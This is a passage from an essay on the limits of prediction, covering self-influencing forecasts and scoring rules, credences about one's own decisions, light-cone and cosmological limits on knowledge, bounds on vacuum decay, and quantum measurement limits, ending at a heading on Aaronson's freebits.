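More than one forecast may also be correct. If a warning of 0.1 or more frightened off the owner's lenders, so that he could no longer pay for maintenance, it might raise the chance of failure from 0.02 to 0.2. Both 0.02 and 0.2 would then be correct forecasts. The engineer could not choose between them on accuracy, although people living below the dam would strongly prefer the forecast that kept it safer.

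A forecaster rewarded for accuracy may still announce an incorrect figure, even when only one figure would be correct. A proper scoring rule sets rewards or penalties so that a forecaster who cannot influence an event does best by reporting her true credence. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* considers forecasters who can influence the event. They gain by being accurate, but also by making the outcome more predictable.

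The first dam shows how large this effect can be. The engineer's penalty is the squared difference between her forecast and the outcome, with failure counted as 1 and survival as 0. If she announces the correct figure of 0.133, her expected penalty is about 0.116. Her lowest expected penalty, about 0.099, comes from announcing 0.225. The real chance of failure is then only 0.0875, so her forecast is far too high, but her warning has made failure less likely and the outcome easier to predict.

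An engineer advising the all-or-nothing owner can avoid these problems by giving him two figures, 0.2 if he leaves the dam alone and 0.02 if he reinforces it. Both are correct whatever he does after reading them. This works only if she can list the responses that matter and estimate the chance under each. Even when no single announcement would be correct, she can still have a credence, but it will differ from whatever number she has announced. If she knows the owner's rule and announces 0.1, for example, she can be confident that the real chance is 0.02. This limits what she can forecast publicly, but gives no reason to think that her own uncertainty is Knightian.

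### Credences about the act one is deciding on

The engineer can estimate how likely the owner is to reinforce the dam, but it is less clear that the owner can, because he is the one deciding. The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that it makes no sense for someone to have probabilities for acts under his control, and Isaac Levi, an American philosopher, defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". In their view, someone who is deliberating should give his options no probabilities at all, not even one half each.

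Spohn's argument relies on the common idea that the bets a person will accept reveal their credences. Suppose the owner prefers to leave the dam alone, but would reinforce it for anything over 4,000 dollars. If he is offered a bet that costs 10,000 dollars and pays 15,000 if he reinforces, he will accept it and reinforce, because he gains 5,000. He would refuse a bet that cost 4,000 and paid 6,000, because he would gain only 2,000. Yet both bets cost two thirds of the prize, so he should accept both if his credence in reinforcing is above two thirds and refuse both if it is below. No credence seems to fit his behaviour.

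In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) starts instead with an owner who prefers to reinforce. If a bet pays him 100 dollars for reinforcing, he should be willing to pay any price up to 100 dollars for it, since he can reinforce and collect. If his credence that he will reinforce is the highest price he would pay divided by the prize, it must be 1, which means he is certain he will reinforce. But Levi holds that an act is not an option for someone who is certain he won't do it. Reinforcing would then be the owner's only option, and the rules of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. To keep those rules useful, Levi denies that the owner should have such a credence while he deliberates.

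The weak point is the link between credences and bets. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz agrees that a deliberating agent has no stable betting rate for his own options, but concludes that credences are not always betting rates. Offering the owner money to reinforce changes how likely he is to do it, so the offer cannot measure the credence he had before. Hájek gives an example without deliberation in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if he had a bet that paid a million dollars for falling asleep. In *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013) argue more generally that credences cannot be betting rates because of such interference.

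Rabinowicz also finds a gap in Levi's reasoning. A motorist behind a slow lorry may want to swerve and accelerate, but he would be unwise to accelerate if he had any doubt that he would swerve. Similarly, the owner may want to take the bet and reinforce, but hesitate to pay for the bet if he is not sure that he will reinforce. Levi replied that this doubt cannot arise if taking the bet and reinforcing is a single option under the owner's control. If it isn't, the owner isn't deliberating about it, and Levi doesn't object to the owner predicting what he will do.

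By 2007 Levi was defending a more modest position than his slogan. He made clear that his argument depends on equating credences with betting rates, and he claimed only that credences about one's own options are useless for deliberation, not that they are incoherent. On this point he and Spohn have a good case. To compare his options, the owner needs the chance of failure if he reinforces and the chance if he does not. He does not need the chance that he will reinforce. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) finds that this holds in both main theories of rational choice, causal and evidential, and concludes that such credences need not be banned. Neither theory permits the fallacy "I am likely to do this, so I should do it".

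The philosopher James Joyce accepts that beliefs about one's own acts play no part in justifying those acts, but he considers such beliefs essential to human agency and freedom. Hájek takes up Joyce's suggestion that a deliberating agent has a special source of evidence. The agent knows his past decisions, as an observer might, but he can also feel himself leaning toward one option. It would be odd if, with this extra evidence, he were the only person unable to estimate what he will do.

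Rabinowicz suggests that such estimates can save an agent time, by letting him give little thought to an unattractive option he is unlikely to choose, and can help explain why some decisions are unstable. In a well-known puzzle, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he believes that Death, an excellent predictor, is waiting in whichever city he will choose. As he leans towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death is there, which makes Damascus more attractive. Leaning back towards Damascus has the opposite effect. The philosopher Brian Skyrms treats deliberation as a similar process, in which an agent keeps revising his credences about which option he will choose according to how good each one looks. The process may settle at credences between 0 and 1, much as the engineer's corrections settled at 0.133.

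Banning these credences would also have awkward consequences for other beliefs. Let *A* be the owner's reinforcing the dam and *E* its failure. As Rabinowicz points out, the probability rules imply

*P*(*A*) = [*P*(*E*) − *P*(*E* | not *A*)] / [*P*(*E* | *A*) − *P*(*E* | not *A*)],

where *P*(*E* | *A*) is the probability of failure given that he reinforces. With chances of 0.02 and 0.2, an owner whose credence in failure is 0.1 must have a credence of (0.1 − 0.2)/(0.02 − 0.2) = 5/9 in reinforcing. So if he can't have a credence about his own act, he can't have one about whether the dam will fail either. He could say only that the chance is 0.02 if he reinforces and 0.2 if he doesn't.

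Hájek objects that the gaps would also come and go for no good reason. On Monday the owner might give a probability of one half to reinforcing on Friday. When he begins to deliberate on Friday, he has to drop that probability, although he has learnt nothing that counts against it. Once he has decided, he has to assign a probability again. Bayes' rule does not allow this, because it changes credences only in response to evidence. A deliberating agent can apparently still make comparisons, too. Hájek is sure that he is more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port, and more likely to do either than to order a shot of petrol.

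These objections make a strong case against banning the credences altogether, but they don't settle the dispute. Vavova thinks a better version of the thesis withstands Hájek's objections. Liu and Price defend a version of it by appealing to what philosophers call transparency. Someone who asks herself whether she believes it is raining normally answers by looking at the weather, without examining her own mind. In the same way, an owner who asks himself whether he will reinforce may find that he is asking whether he should. If so, he answers by deciding and doesn't need a separate prediction.

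Even if Spohn and Levi were entirely right, the resulting uncertainty would be unusually harmless. The owner would have no probability for the dam's failure, but he would still have every probability he needed to decide whether to reinforce it. The people downstream need a single probability of failure to plan an evacuation, and they can reach one by estimating what the owner will do, which neither Spohn nor Levi objects to.

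### Predicting later decisions and mistakes

Many assessments depend on what the assessor will do later. Suppose the dam's owner installs an alarm that always gives warning in time, and plans to reinforce the dam if the alarm sounds. Without reinforcement, the chance of failure is 0.2. If he were certain to act on the alarm, the risk would be zero. If he thinks there is a one in four chance that he will put off the work until it is too late, the risk is 0.05.

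Levi permits this calculation because the owner is not yet deciding how to respond to the alarm. Levi thinks that people can predict their own later choices just as they predict other people's. He also denies that an agent can choose a plan covering several decisions as a single option at the start. The owner can choose today to install the alarm, but he cannot also choose today to obey it unless he commits himself somehow, such as through a contract that requires the builders to start work when it sounds.

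Predicting one's own failings can look like making excuses for them. *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues that people may sometimes use such predictions when deciding what to do, but that the standards a fully rational and strong-willed person would follow still carry some weight for people who expect to fall short of them. An owner who expects to ignore the alarm has a reason to reinforce now, but his prediction gives him no reason to ignore the alarm when it sounds.

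Mistakes are easier to predict than decisions in one respect, since people don't usually deliberate about whether to make one. Hájek observes that a rational agent needn't be certain of her own rationality, and may have to doubt it given her evidence. An engineer can therefore count her past errors as she would a colleague's. If she finds that her estimates have been half what they should be, she will probably start to double them, and her record will no longer describe her new estimates. But if she finds that her inspections miss one crack in twenty, she may be able to do little except allow for it, because she still doesn't know which cracks she will miss.

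## What the speed of light keeps from an observer

Sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth. If the Sun had gone out five minutes ago, nobody here could know it yet, however good their instruments or memory. An observer's past light cone consists of all the events from which a signal no faster than light could have reached her by now. The name comes from diagrams in which time runs upwards and these events fill a cone with the observer at its tip. For an observer on Earth, the cone includes what happened on the Sun ten minutes ago but not what happened there five minutes ago.

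The expansion of the universe creates two further boundaries. The particle horizon marks the distance to the farthest matter whose signals have had time to reach us since the Big Bang. It is now about 46 billion light-years away, although the universe is only 13.8 billion years old, because space kept expanding while the light travelled. The cosmic event horizon separates the events happening now that we will eventually be able to see from those we never will, and in the standard cosmological model it is 16 to 17 billion light-years away. We can see many galaxies between these two distances as they were billions of years ago, but no signal they send today will ever reach us.

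### Predicting tomorrow

Suppose the laws of physics are deterministic and space is flat, with no gravity to bend the paths of light. At noon today, an observer wants to predict with certainty what will happen where she is at noon tomorrow. Anything within one light-day of her, about 26 billion kilometres or nearly six times the distance from the Sun to Neptune, could affect the outcome. A complete description of this ball of space at noon today would therefore be enough to predict what happens at its centre at noon tomorrow. But information from the edge of the ball takes a day to reach her, so she can't have all the data until noon tomorrow, when she can observe the outcome directly.

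A shorter forecast doesn't help, because to predict an hour ahead she needs data from a ball one light-hour in radius, and news from its edge takes an hour to reach her. Older data doesn't help either. To predict tomorrow from yesterday's data, she would need a ball two light-days in radius, and news from its edge won't arrive until tomorrow. A flash of light that will reach her tomorrow is travelling as fast as any warning of it could. This limit is independent of Breuer's theorem, since it would apply even to an observer with unlimited memory.

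*Prediction in General Relativity* (Geroch, 1977) turns the argument into a definition by separating determining an event from predicting it. A region of space at one moment determines an event if every signal that could affect the event must pass through that region. To predict the event, an observer must have such a region in her past light cone while the event is still outside that cone. In flat spacetime no event meets both conditions for any observer, so she can make only "retrodictions" with certainty, about things that have already happened. Newtonian physics has the opposite problem because it sets no limit on speed. News could arrive instantly, but bodies could also arrive from infinitely far away without appearing in the initial data.

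Some curved spacetimes do allow prediction. Suppose a universe neither expands nor contracts, and its space closes up on itself like the surface of a sphere, with a circumference of ten light-years. No place is more than five light-years from the observer, so after five years she could have received news of the whole of space as it was at the start, and could calculate everything that happens afterwards. Geroch showed that an observer can predict an event and later witness it only in a universe whose space closes up on itself.

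Mark Hogarth, a philosopher who took up the subject in 1993, concluded that "the prospect of predicting the future looks pretty bleak". Manchak (2008), in *Is Prediction Possible in General Relativity?*, was more pessimistic. He counted a claim about the future as a prediction only if the observer knows it would hold in every spacetime compatible with what she could have seen. Under this definition, prediction is essentially impossible even in a closed universe.

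Yet physicists have used general relativity to predict correctly how far the Sun bends starlight. McCoy (2015), in an essay also called *Prediction in General Relativity*, thinks the impossibility results depend on an unrealistic observer. Nobody could collect complete data even from inside their own past light cone, because light scatters on the way. Radiation dense enough to carry all the data would also curve a spacetime that was supposed to be flat. Real observers always have to fill gaps in their data, and McCoy argues that they can do so beyond the light cone too, by the same kind of induction that leads them to expect Einstein's equation to hold tomorrow.

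This seems right about ordinary prediction, but such prediction is not certain. Someone predicting what will happen tomorrow has to judge how likely it is that something she can't yet see is already on its way. Whether she can put a number on that likelihood depends on what the thing is.

### Different universes with the same view

An observer who knew everything in her past light cone would still not know what the universe as a whole is like. Norton (2009), in *Observationally Indistinguishable Spacetimes*, compares her to an ant on an endless flat sheet of paper that can survey only the surrounding 10,000 square feet. Wherever the ant goes, it cannot distinguish this sheet from one rolled into a cylinder a mile in circumference.

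The philosopher Clark Glymour described pairs of universes like this in 1977. In the same volume, Malament proposed a weaker definition in *Observationally Indistinguishable Space-times*. Under this definition, one spacetime is observationally indistinguishable from another if every past light cone in the first has an exact copy somewhere in the second. No observer in the first can then rule out the second, although an observer in the second might see something that rules out the first. Malament suspected that nearly every spacetime has a counterpart of this kind and sketched an argument for it. Manchak proved the claim in *Can we know the global structure of spacetime?* (2009).

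Manchak (2025), in *The Universe Is Unknowable From Within It*, explains the proof for general readers. It starts from any spacetime A and a list of events p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>, p<sub>3</sub> and so on, chosen so that every past light cone in A fits inside the past light cone of some event on the list. The construction then joins infinitely many copies of A into a chain:

- In the first copy, choose a place outside the past light cone of p<sub>1</sub> and cut a slit there. Cut a matching slit in the second copy and join the edges crosswise, so that whatever enters one slit comes out of the other.
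- Join the second copy to the third in the same way, with slits outside the past light cone of p<sub>2</sub>.
- Carry on along the list, using every other copy as a spacer.

The chain differs from A because it is full of wormholes. But the first copy contains the past light cone of p<sub>1</sub> intact, the third contains that of p<sub>2</sub>, and so on. Everything that any observer in A could see therefore also occurs somewhere in the chain. The only exceptions to the theorem are spacetimes in which a single event's past light cone contains all of spacetime, which requires a form of time travel.

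An observer cannot rule out the chain by assuming the known laws of physics. Cutting and joining leaves the surroundings of every remaining point unchanged, so the chain obeys any law that concerns only what happens locally, including Einstein's equation. Its large-scale structure can still differ. *Determinism and general relativity* (2020) points out that this includes global hyperbolicity, the property a spacetime needs if its state at one time is to fix all the rest, so observation may not be able to establish even that the universe is deterministic. In *Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe*, Linford (2026) applies similar constructions to the Big Bang. He argues that nobody can infer from observation that the whole of physical reality had a beginning, since the standard expanding models filled with dust have observationally indistinguishable alternatives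 that lack one.

### Can induction choose between them?

Nobody has ever seen a wormhole between universes, so it seems reasonable to expect that nobody will. Norton acknowledges that this argument has some force. He compares flat spacetime with a truncated version that ends at a certain moment. Every observer's past looks the same in both, but whenever people have waited another millisecond, time has continued, so ordinary induction favours the spacetime that continues.

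Norton can't find anything to justify the inference. In radioactive decay, quantum theory supplies the chances. An atom has a one in two chance of decaying within one half-life and a 0.999 chance of decaying within ten. Relativity only lists the possible spacetimes, without assigning them chances. General principles don't justify the inference either. The principle that what has always happened will go on happening would rule out a universe that ends in a collapse, even though observers there have the same unbroken record of milliseconds until the end. A preference for simplicity counts against duplicate universes, but the idea that nature creates everything it can counts in favour of them. Physicists have used that idea to reject truncated spacetimes. An observer could build such principles into her prior, but Norton thinks the resulting probabilities would be no more secure than the principles.

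McCoy would reply that induction needs no special justification here, because anyone who trusts it for the laws already relies on it beyond what she has seen. Linford answers that the laws can't show which rival is correct, since both are consistent with them. Calling the chain of wormholes far-fetched isn't enough either, because it is one rival among many, and what matters is the probability that at least one of them is correct. He also gives a physical reason for caution. In inflationary cosmology, the visible universe is uniform because it grew from one tiny region, which may have been quite unlike the rest. If so, looking further across the visible universe only adds samples from a region that may not be representative.

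Induction therefore works better for predicting tomorrow than for describing the whole universe. The theorems give no positive reason to expect a wormhole, and an observer who plans without one is assuming that one more day will match a long record. She has no comparable record for the overall shape of spacetime. Informed people may thus never agree on a probability that the universe had a beginning, and in that sense the uncertainty is Knightian. But the theorems show only that observation and local laws don't logically settle the answer, not that each person lacks a credence.

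### A burst with no warning

Gamma-ray bursts are brief, intense flashes of radiation from exploding or colliding stars, and one close enough could sterilise the Earth. A burst that will hit us tomorrow set out long ago, but it is outside our past light cone until it arrives, so no telescope could warn us of the radiation itself.

Satellites detect roughly one gamma-ray burst a day, nearly all from very distant galaxies. These bursts were too far away to harm us, so our survival doesn't bias the count. From the number of bursts and the number of galaxies like ours, astronomers can estimate how often one should occur dangerously nearby. To take an invented figure, a rate of one every 500 million years would mean a chance of one in 5 million over the next century. Knight would have called this a statistical probability, like an insurer's figure for fires, even though we would get no warning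 of a particular burst. The estimate may be off by a large factor, since our galaxy may not be typical, but further observations can improve it.

### Putting a limit on vacuum decay

We cannot estimate how often vacuum decay happens by counting past cases. Empty space may be metastable, meaning that it has settled into a state with more than the lowest possible energy. If a bubble of lower-energy vacuum formed somewhere, it would spread at practically the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. We could not watch this happen to another galaxy, because the light from the disaster would arrive together with the bubble.

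The long survival of life on Earth does not show that such bubbles are rare either. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that observers exist only in places that have escaped. Even if vacuum decay typically sterilised a region every 10,000 years, the survivors would find no such event in their past. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date when the Earth formed as evidence, because this bias would not affect it.

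Let τ be the average time before a region of space is destroyed. If the rate is constant, the chance that the region survives for a time *t* is *e*<sup>−*t*/τ</sup>. Let *f*(*t*) be the rate at which habitable planets would form at a time *t* after the Big Bang if there were no vacuum decay, which Tegmark and Bostrom took from earlier simulations. Among planets that have observers on them, the distribution of formation dates is then proportional to

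*f*(*t*) × *e*<sup>−*t*/τ</sup>.

The time between when a planet forms and when observers appear on it cancels out, because the risk during that time reduces the numbers for early and late planets by the same proportion.

A short τ therefore means that most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early. For example, decay lowers the ratio of planets formed 9 billion years after the Big Bang to those formed 5 billion years after it. The ratio falls to about two thirds of its value without decay if τ is 10 billion years, and to less than a fiftieth if τ is 1 billion years.

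The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If these catastrophes struck a given place once every 2.5 billion years on average, only 5 per cent of observers would live on a planet that formed that late or later. If they struck once every 1.1 billion years, only one in a thousand would. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude, at 99.9 per cent confidence, that the catastrophes strike a given place no more than about once in a billion years.

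The physicist Adrian Kent objected to the first version of the argument in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005). He explains that the factor *e*<sup>−*t*/τ</sup> is justified only if the danger threatens a region both before and after its planet forms. Asteroids don't meet this condition, because they cannot destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet. If the danger begins when the planet forms, early and late planets face the same risk by the time they have observers, so the rate cannot be inferred from the Earth's formation date. Vacuum decay meets the condition, because a bubble would destroy the gas from which a planet would have formed. The revised paper acknowledges Kent and uses the formation date only for vacuum decay. For black holes or exotic matter that might swallow planets, it relies on planets and very old stars that have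 visibly survived.

The bound on vacuum decay still depends on several assumptions. The rate must have been roughly constant since the Big Bang, since a danger that began recently would have left the distribution of formation dates unchanged. The simulations of planet formation must be about right, though Tegmark and Bostrom allow for errors of around 20 per cent. Observers must take about as long to evolve on late planets as on early ones. We must also treat the Earth as a random draw from all the planets with observers, which is a principle of reasoning that astronomers cannot check. Finally, the calculation leaves out the fact that bubbles could start anywhere in a region's past light cone, whose volume grows faster than the region's age. Allowing for this would tighten the limit.

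Even if every assumption is granted, the result is an upper limit on the decay rate, not a probability distribution over rates. A distribution would require a prior for τ, including some credence that the vacuum is stable and will never decay. Physicists disagree widely about whether it is stable. In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), 20 experts gave an average chance of 45 per cent that our vacuum is metastable, with answers from effectively 0 to 95 per cent. *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?* derives a minimum rate of one in 96 billion years, but only by assuming that the universe cannot last long enough for random fluctuations to produce infinitely many observations. Accepting both arguments would still leave a range whose highest rate is nearly a hundred times its lowest.

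An upper limit on a risk can be enough to act on. Over fifty years, a rate of one in a billion a year adds at most one in 20 million to the chance that the engineer's dam will be destroyed, which is too little to affect a decision that depends on a figure of 1.5 per cent. An upper limit may not be enough for people deciding whether to run a particle accelerator that might set off such a disaster. Tegmark and Bostrom cite a report that natural collisions would trigger one at least 1,000 times as often as the machine would, and they put the machine's risk below one in a trillion a year. Kent replies that the report supports a factor of only ten on the most cautious assumptions, and that nobody had shown the chance of those assumptions being true to be below one in a trillion. He also doubts that a risk of one in a trillion is small enough when the loss would include all future generations.

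A usable probability for a distant hazard requires events that someone can count without her own survival biasing the count, as with gamma-ray bursts. Vacuum decay has a usable upper limit, as long as every rate below it leads to the same decision. There is no usable probability or limit for whether the universe had a beginning or whether wormholes exist beyond our horizon, but an engineer doesn't need those answers to build a dam.

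## Quantum limits on measurement and whether they leave more than chance

Quantum mechanics limits what an observer can learn even about an object on the table in front of her. She can't overcome these limits by waiting for a signal to arrive, as she can with the limit set by the speed of light, at least for nearby events.

Popular accounts often merge three of these limits under the name of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle: no preparation gives a particle sharp values of both position and momentum, no device can measure certain pairs of quantities together without adding noise, and no machine can copy an unknown quantum state.

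### The spread in position and momentum

Suppose a laboratory prepares a million electrons in exactly the same way, then measures the position of half of them and the momentum (mass times velocity) of the other half. Each set of results has a spread, which physicists measure by its standard deviation, Δ*x* for position and Δ*p* for momentum. Whatever the preparation,

Δ*x* × Δ*p* ≥ *ħ*/2,

where *ħ*, the reduced Planck constant, is about 1.05 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds.

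If the spread in an electron's position is 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, roughly the size of an atom, the spread in its momentum must be at least 5.3 × 10<sup>−25</sup> kilogram-metres per second. Dividing by the electron's mass gives a spread in velocity of at least about 580 kilometres per second. One second after its release, the electron could be hundreds of kilometres away in either direction.

Nobody in this experiment measures both quantities on the same electron, so the inequality doesn't come from instruments disturbing what they measure, and Turing's point about instruments doesn't explain it. The inequality matters much less for heavier objects. For a one-milligram grain in the foundation of the engineer's dam, the same precision in position allows a spread in velocity so small that a freely drifting grain would move less than a billionth of a metre in fifty years.

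### Measuring two spins at once

Electrons also have a property called spin. A device that measures spin along a chosen direction finds it pointing either that way or the opposite way. Physicists represent the state of a spin by an arrow **r** at most 1 unit long, which reaches that length only if the state is as definite as quantum theory allows. If the arrow's component along the chosen direction is *c*, the chance of finding the spin pointing that way is (1 + *c*)/2. When the device is vertical, an arrow of length 1 pointing straight up gives "up" every time, and a horizontal arrow gives "up" half the time.

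No single device can accurately measure both vertical spin (up or down) and horizontal spin (right or left). But *On the notion of coexistence in quantum mechanics* (2009) explains that one device can measure blurred versions of such quantities together. A measurement with sharpness *η* is like one that gives the accurate result with probability *η* and otherwise tosses a fair coin. If the accurate measurement has a (1 + *c*)/2 chance of giving "up", the blurred one has a (1 + *ηc*)/2 chance. For two perpendicular directions with equal blur, *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (2010) states that a joint measurement is possible if and only if *η* is at most 1/√2, or about 0.707.

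A device can reach this limit by tossing a fair coin to choose between two accurate measurements:

- On heads, it measures along the diagonal between up and right, and reports either "up and right" or "down and left".
- On tails, it measures along the diagonal between up and left, and reports either "up and left" or "down and right".

An arrow pointing straight up has a component of 1/√2 (about 0.707) along both diagonals, so the device reports "up" with probability (1 + 0.707)/2, or about 85 per cent. It reports "right" half the time, which is the correct rate. If the arrow points right, these two probabilities are swapped.

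To see why no device can do better, let *a* be 1 if a report includes "up" and −1 if it includes "down", and let *b* be 1 for "right" and −1 for "left". In quantum theory, each of the four reports has a weight *w* and an arrow **v** no longer than 1, and its chance of occurring is *w*(1 + **v**·**r**). The weights add up to 1. Let **z** and **x** be arrows of length 1 pointing up and right. For both measurements to have sharpness *η*, the sum of *aw***v** over the four reports must be *η***z**, and the sum of *bw***v** must be *η***x**. It follows that

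2*η* = sum of *w***v**·(*a***z** + *b***x**).

The arrow *a***z** + *b***x** is a diagonal of length √2, so its product with **v** is at most √2. The weighted average of these products is therefore also at most √2, so *η* cannot exceed 1/√2.

A device that measures vertical spin perfectly can give no information about horizontal spin. *The complementarity of quantum observables* gives the general rule that a perfectly sharp quantity can be measured together only with quantities that commute with it, meaning that the order in which they act makes no difference. Adding a third perpendicular direction to the measurement lowers the limit on sharpness to 1/√3, so each report is right at most 79 per cent of the time. The blurs in a joint measurement of position and momentum must be related in the same way as the spreads of some quantum state, so their product is also at least *ħ*/2.

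An observer can't escape quantum limits on measurement by measuring herself. *Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement* (1998) concludes that an automaton measuring itself can predict and measure two incompatible quantities, but cannot know both values at the same time. Fankhauser and colleagues' model of classical particles leads to a similar limit, although the model is deterministic.

### What counts as an error

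Werner Heisenberg introduced his uncertainty principle in 1927 with a thought experiment about finding an electron with a microscope. The observer has to bounce light off the electron, and light of a shorter wavelength locates it more precisely but disturbs its momentum more. Heisenberg estimated that the product of the position error and the momentum disturbance was about the size of Planck's constant. The inequality for Δ*x* and Δ*p* doesn't prove this relation, because it concerns separate measurements on separate electrons.

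In 2003 the Japanese physicist Masanao Ozawa showed that, as he defined error and disturbance, their product can be as small as one likes. If *E* is the error in position and *D* the disturbance of momentum, the limit he proved is

*ED* + *E*Δ*p* + *D*Δ*x* ≥ *ħ*/2.

Experiments in 2012 with neutrons in Vienna and photons in Toronto agreed with versions of this inequality and violated the corresponding versions of Heisenberg's. In 2013, Paul Busch, Pekka Lahti and Reinhard Werner published a proof of Heisenberg's inequality.

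These results don't contradict each other, because they use different definitions of error. Suppose a fake instrument always reports a position of zero without interacting with the electron. Ozawa's error is the typical difference between the reported and actual position for an electron in a particular state. If the electron's position is spread by 10<sup>−10</sup> metres around zero, the error is only 10<sup>−10</sup> metres. The disturbance is zero, so the product of error and disturbance is also zero. Busch, Lahti and Werner compare an instrument's results with those of an accurate one and take the worst case over all states, which makes the fake instrument's error infinite.

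Busch and his colleagues objected that Ozawa's measure of error can be zero even for an instrument whose results have the wrong distribution. Ozawa's defenders replied that a worst-case figure measures how good the instrument is, but not what happened to a particular electron. Both measures are useful, but an observer who wants to learn something should prefer the worst-case one, because the fake instrument is accurate only for electrons whose position she already knew.

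### Why an unknown state cannot be copied

If a machine could copy spins, an observer could measure the vertical spin of the original and the horizontal spin of the copy, both with full precision. The limit on joint measurement therefore rules out such a machine. But copying would not evade the inequality for position and momentum, because a million copies of an electron would show the same spreads as a million electrons prepared in the same way.

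The no-cloning theorem, which says that no physical process can copy an arbitrary unknown state, also has a short direct proof, which Aaronson gives. A spin can be in a combination *α*|up⟩ + *β*|down⟩, where *α* and *β* are numbers called amplitudes, whose squared sizes are the chances of the two results. Suppose a machine turns one up spin into two and one down spin into two. Quantum processes are linear, so they act on each part of a combination separately. The machine therefore turns the combination into

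*α*|up, up⟩ + *β*|down, down⟩.

Two real copies would instead be in the state

*α*<sup>2</sup>|up, up⟩ + *αβ*|up, down⟩ + *αβ*|down, up⟩ + *β*<sup>2</sup>|down, down⟩.

If *α* and *β* are both 1/√2, vertical measurements on the machine's two spins always agree, while measurements on two real copies would agree half the time.

An observer who knows how somebody prepared a state can still make a copy by repeating the preparation. If she has many spins from the same source, she can work out their state by measuring them along different directions. But if she has only one spin of unknown origin, a measurement gives her "up" or "down" and destroys the rest of the information.

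### What chance remains when the state is known

Suppose an observer knows that a spin's arrow has length 1 and is 60 degrees from the vertical. Its vertical component is 0.5, so the chance of "up" is exactly 75 per cent. Knight would have called this figure an a priori probability. Anyone who knows the state will agree on it and can hold it as a precise credence, and there are only two possible results, so the uncertainty is not Knightian in any of the three senses.

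An observer can also calculate exact chances if she knows only how the source's states are selected. If a fair coin toss determines whether the arrow points up or right, she averages the two arrows and uses the result in the same formula. For larger systems, a table of numbers called a density matrix replaces the arrow.

Physicists disagree about whether the quantum state is a complete description. In theories where measurement or some spontaneous process makes the state collapse at random, the state is complete and the chance is part of nature. In the many-worlds interpretation, the state is also complete but never collapses. Every result occurs in some branch of the world, so it is hard to explain what the 75 per cent is a chance of. In David Bohm's theory, the state is incomplete because particles also have definite positions that determine every result. Supporters of QBism think the state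 records an agent's credences about what she will experience rather than describing the world.

A game shows what theories like Bohm's must give up. Two players in separate rooms each receive a random bit, 0 or 1, and answer with a bit of their own. They win if their answers match, except when both received a 1, in which case their answers must differ. With a plan agreed beforehand, they can win at most three games in four, for example by always answering 0. If they measure particles in a shared quantum state, they can win about 85 per cent of the time. John Bell's theorem, which lies behind this result, rules out predetermined answers carried by the particles, unless the particles influence each other faster than light, as Bohm accepted, or the choice of measurements is correlated with those answers.

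None of this changes the observer's forecast. As Aaronson notes, Bohm's theory makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics, because it moves all the randomness into the particles' positions at the beginning of time. A Bohmian observer lacks a complete model, but if those positions had the standard distribution, her ignorance is like not knowing the order of a well-shuffled deck. The three limits therefore leave her with risk rather than Knightian uncertainty, as long as she knows the quantum state or at least the chances of the different states.

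### A quantum origin for everyday chances

Albrecht and Phillips (2012) argue in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* that every successful practical use of probability has a quantum origin, whereas Laplace saw chance as only ignorance.

They begin with colliding billiard balls. Quantum uncertainty about a ball's path makes it uncertain how squarely the ball will hit the next one, which makes its path afterwards more uncertain. Each collision multiplies the uncertainty by 1 + 2*l*/*r*, where *r* is a ball's radius and *l* is the distance between collisions. For balls with a radius of 2.9 centimetres that travel a metre between collisions, the uncertainty starts at no less than 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup> metres and grows about seventyfold each time. After eight collisions it is as large as the ball's radius, so it affects which balls collide. Bumper cars would need 25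 collisions to reach that point, and molecules in air or water need only one.

Albrecht and Phillips then apply this to a coin toss. Human nerves have a timing uncertainty of about a millisecond, which may come from molecules jostling in the fluid around them. They estimate that this changes the number of turns a coin makes by about half a turn, enough to decide between heads and tails. They offer this only as a plausibility argument, and their figures favour the claim. The coin is one centimetre across, turns more than 600 times a second, and leaves the hand at 10 metres per second, fast enough to rise about five metres on Earth. At 40 turns a second, the same timing uncertainty would change the result by only about 0.03 of a turn. The claim could still be true, since people also vary in how hard they toss, but the estimate doesn't establish it.

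The physicist Sean Carroll proposed a counterexample. People could bet on the millionth digit of π, which no quantum event can change, and odds based on a one-in-ten chance for each possible digit seem fair. Albrecht and Phillips reply that somebody has to choose which position in π to bet on. A person who knew π well enough could choose only positions that contain a 1, so the bet is fair only if the choice is independent of the digits. They trace that independence to quantum noise in the chooser's brain or in a roulette wheel used to make the choice.

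This is a reasonable account of why a series of such bets pays out as expected. It is less convincing for someone who has already picked the millionth digit but hasn't looked it up, since she still seems entitled to a credence of one in ten. Albrecht and Phillips limit their claim to randomness in physical systems and set aside people's credences about theories. So even if they are right, they have explained why shuffling a deck justifies exact probabilities, but they have not supplied any for a deck that a stranger has arranged.

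Albrecht and Phillips also think that nobody should simply add a probability where quantum theory gives none. Suppose that a very large universe contains two exact copies of an observer, one in place A and one in place B, who are about to do the same experiment. The quantum state might give a 90 per cent chance of a positive result in A and a 20 per cent chance in B. It gives no probability that the observer is the copy in A, so her own chance of a positive result could be anything from 20 to 90 per cent. Some cosmologists fill the gap by assigning each copy a probability. Albrecht and Phillips say that the theory doesn't determine her chance, and Aaronson thinks that uncertainty about who and where one is "bears all the marks of Knightian uncertainty".

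### Aaronson's freebits

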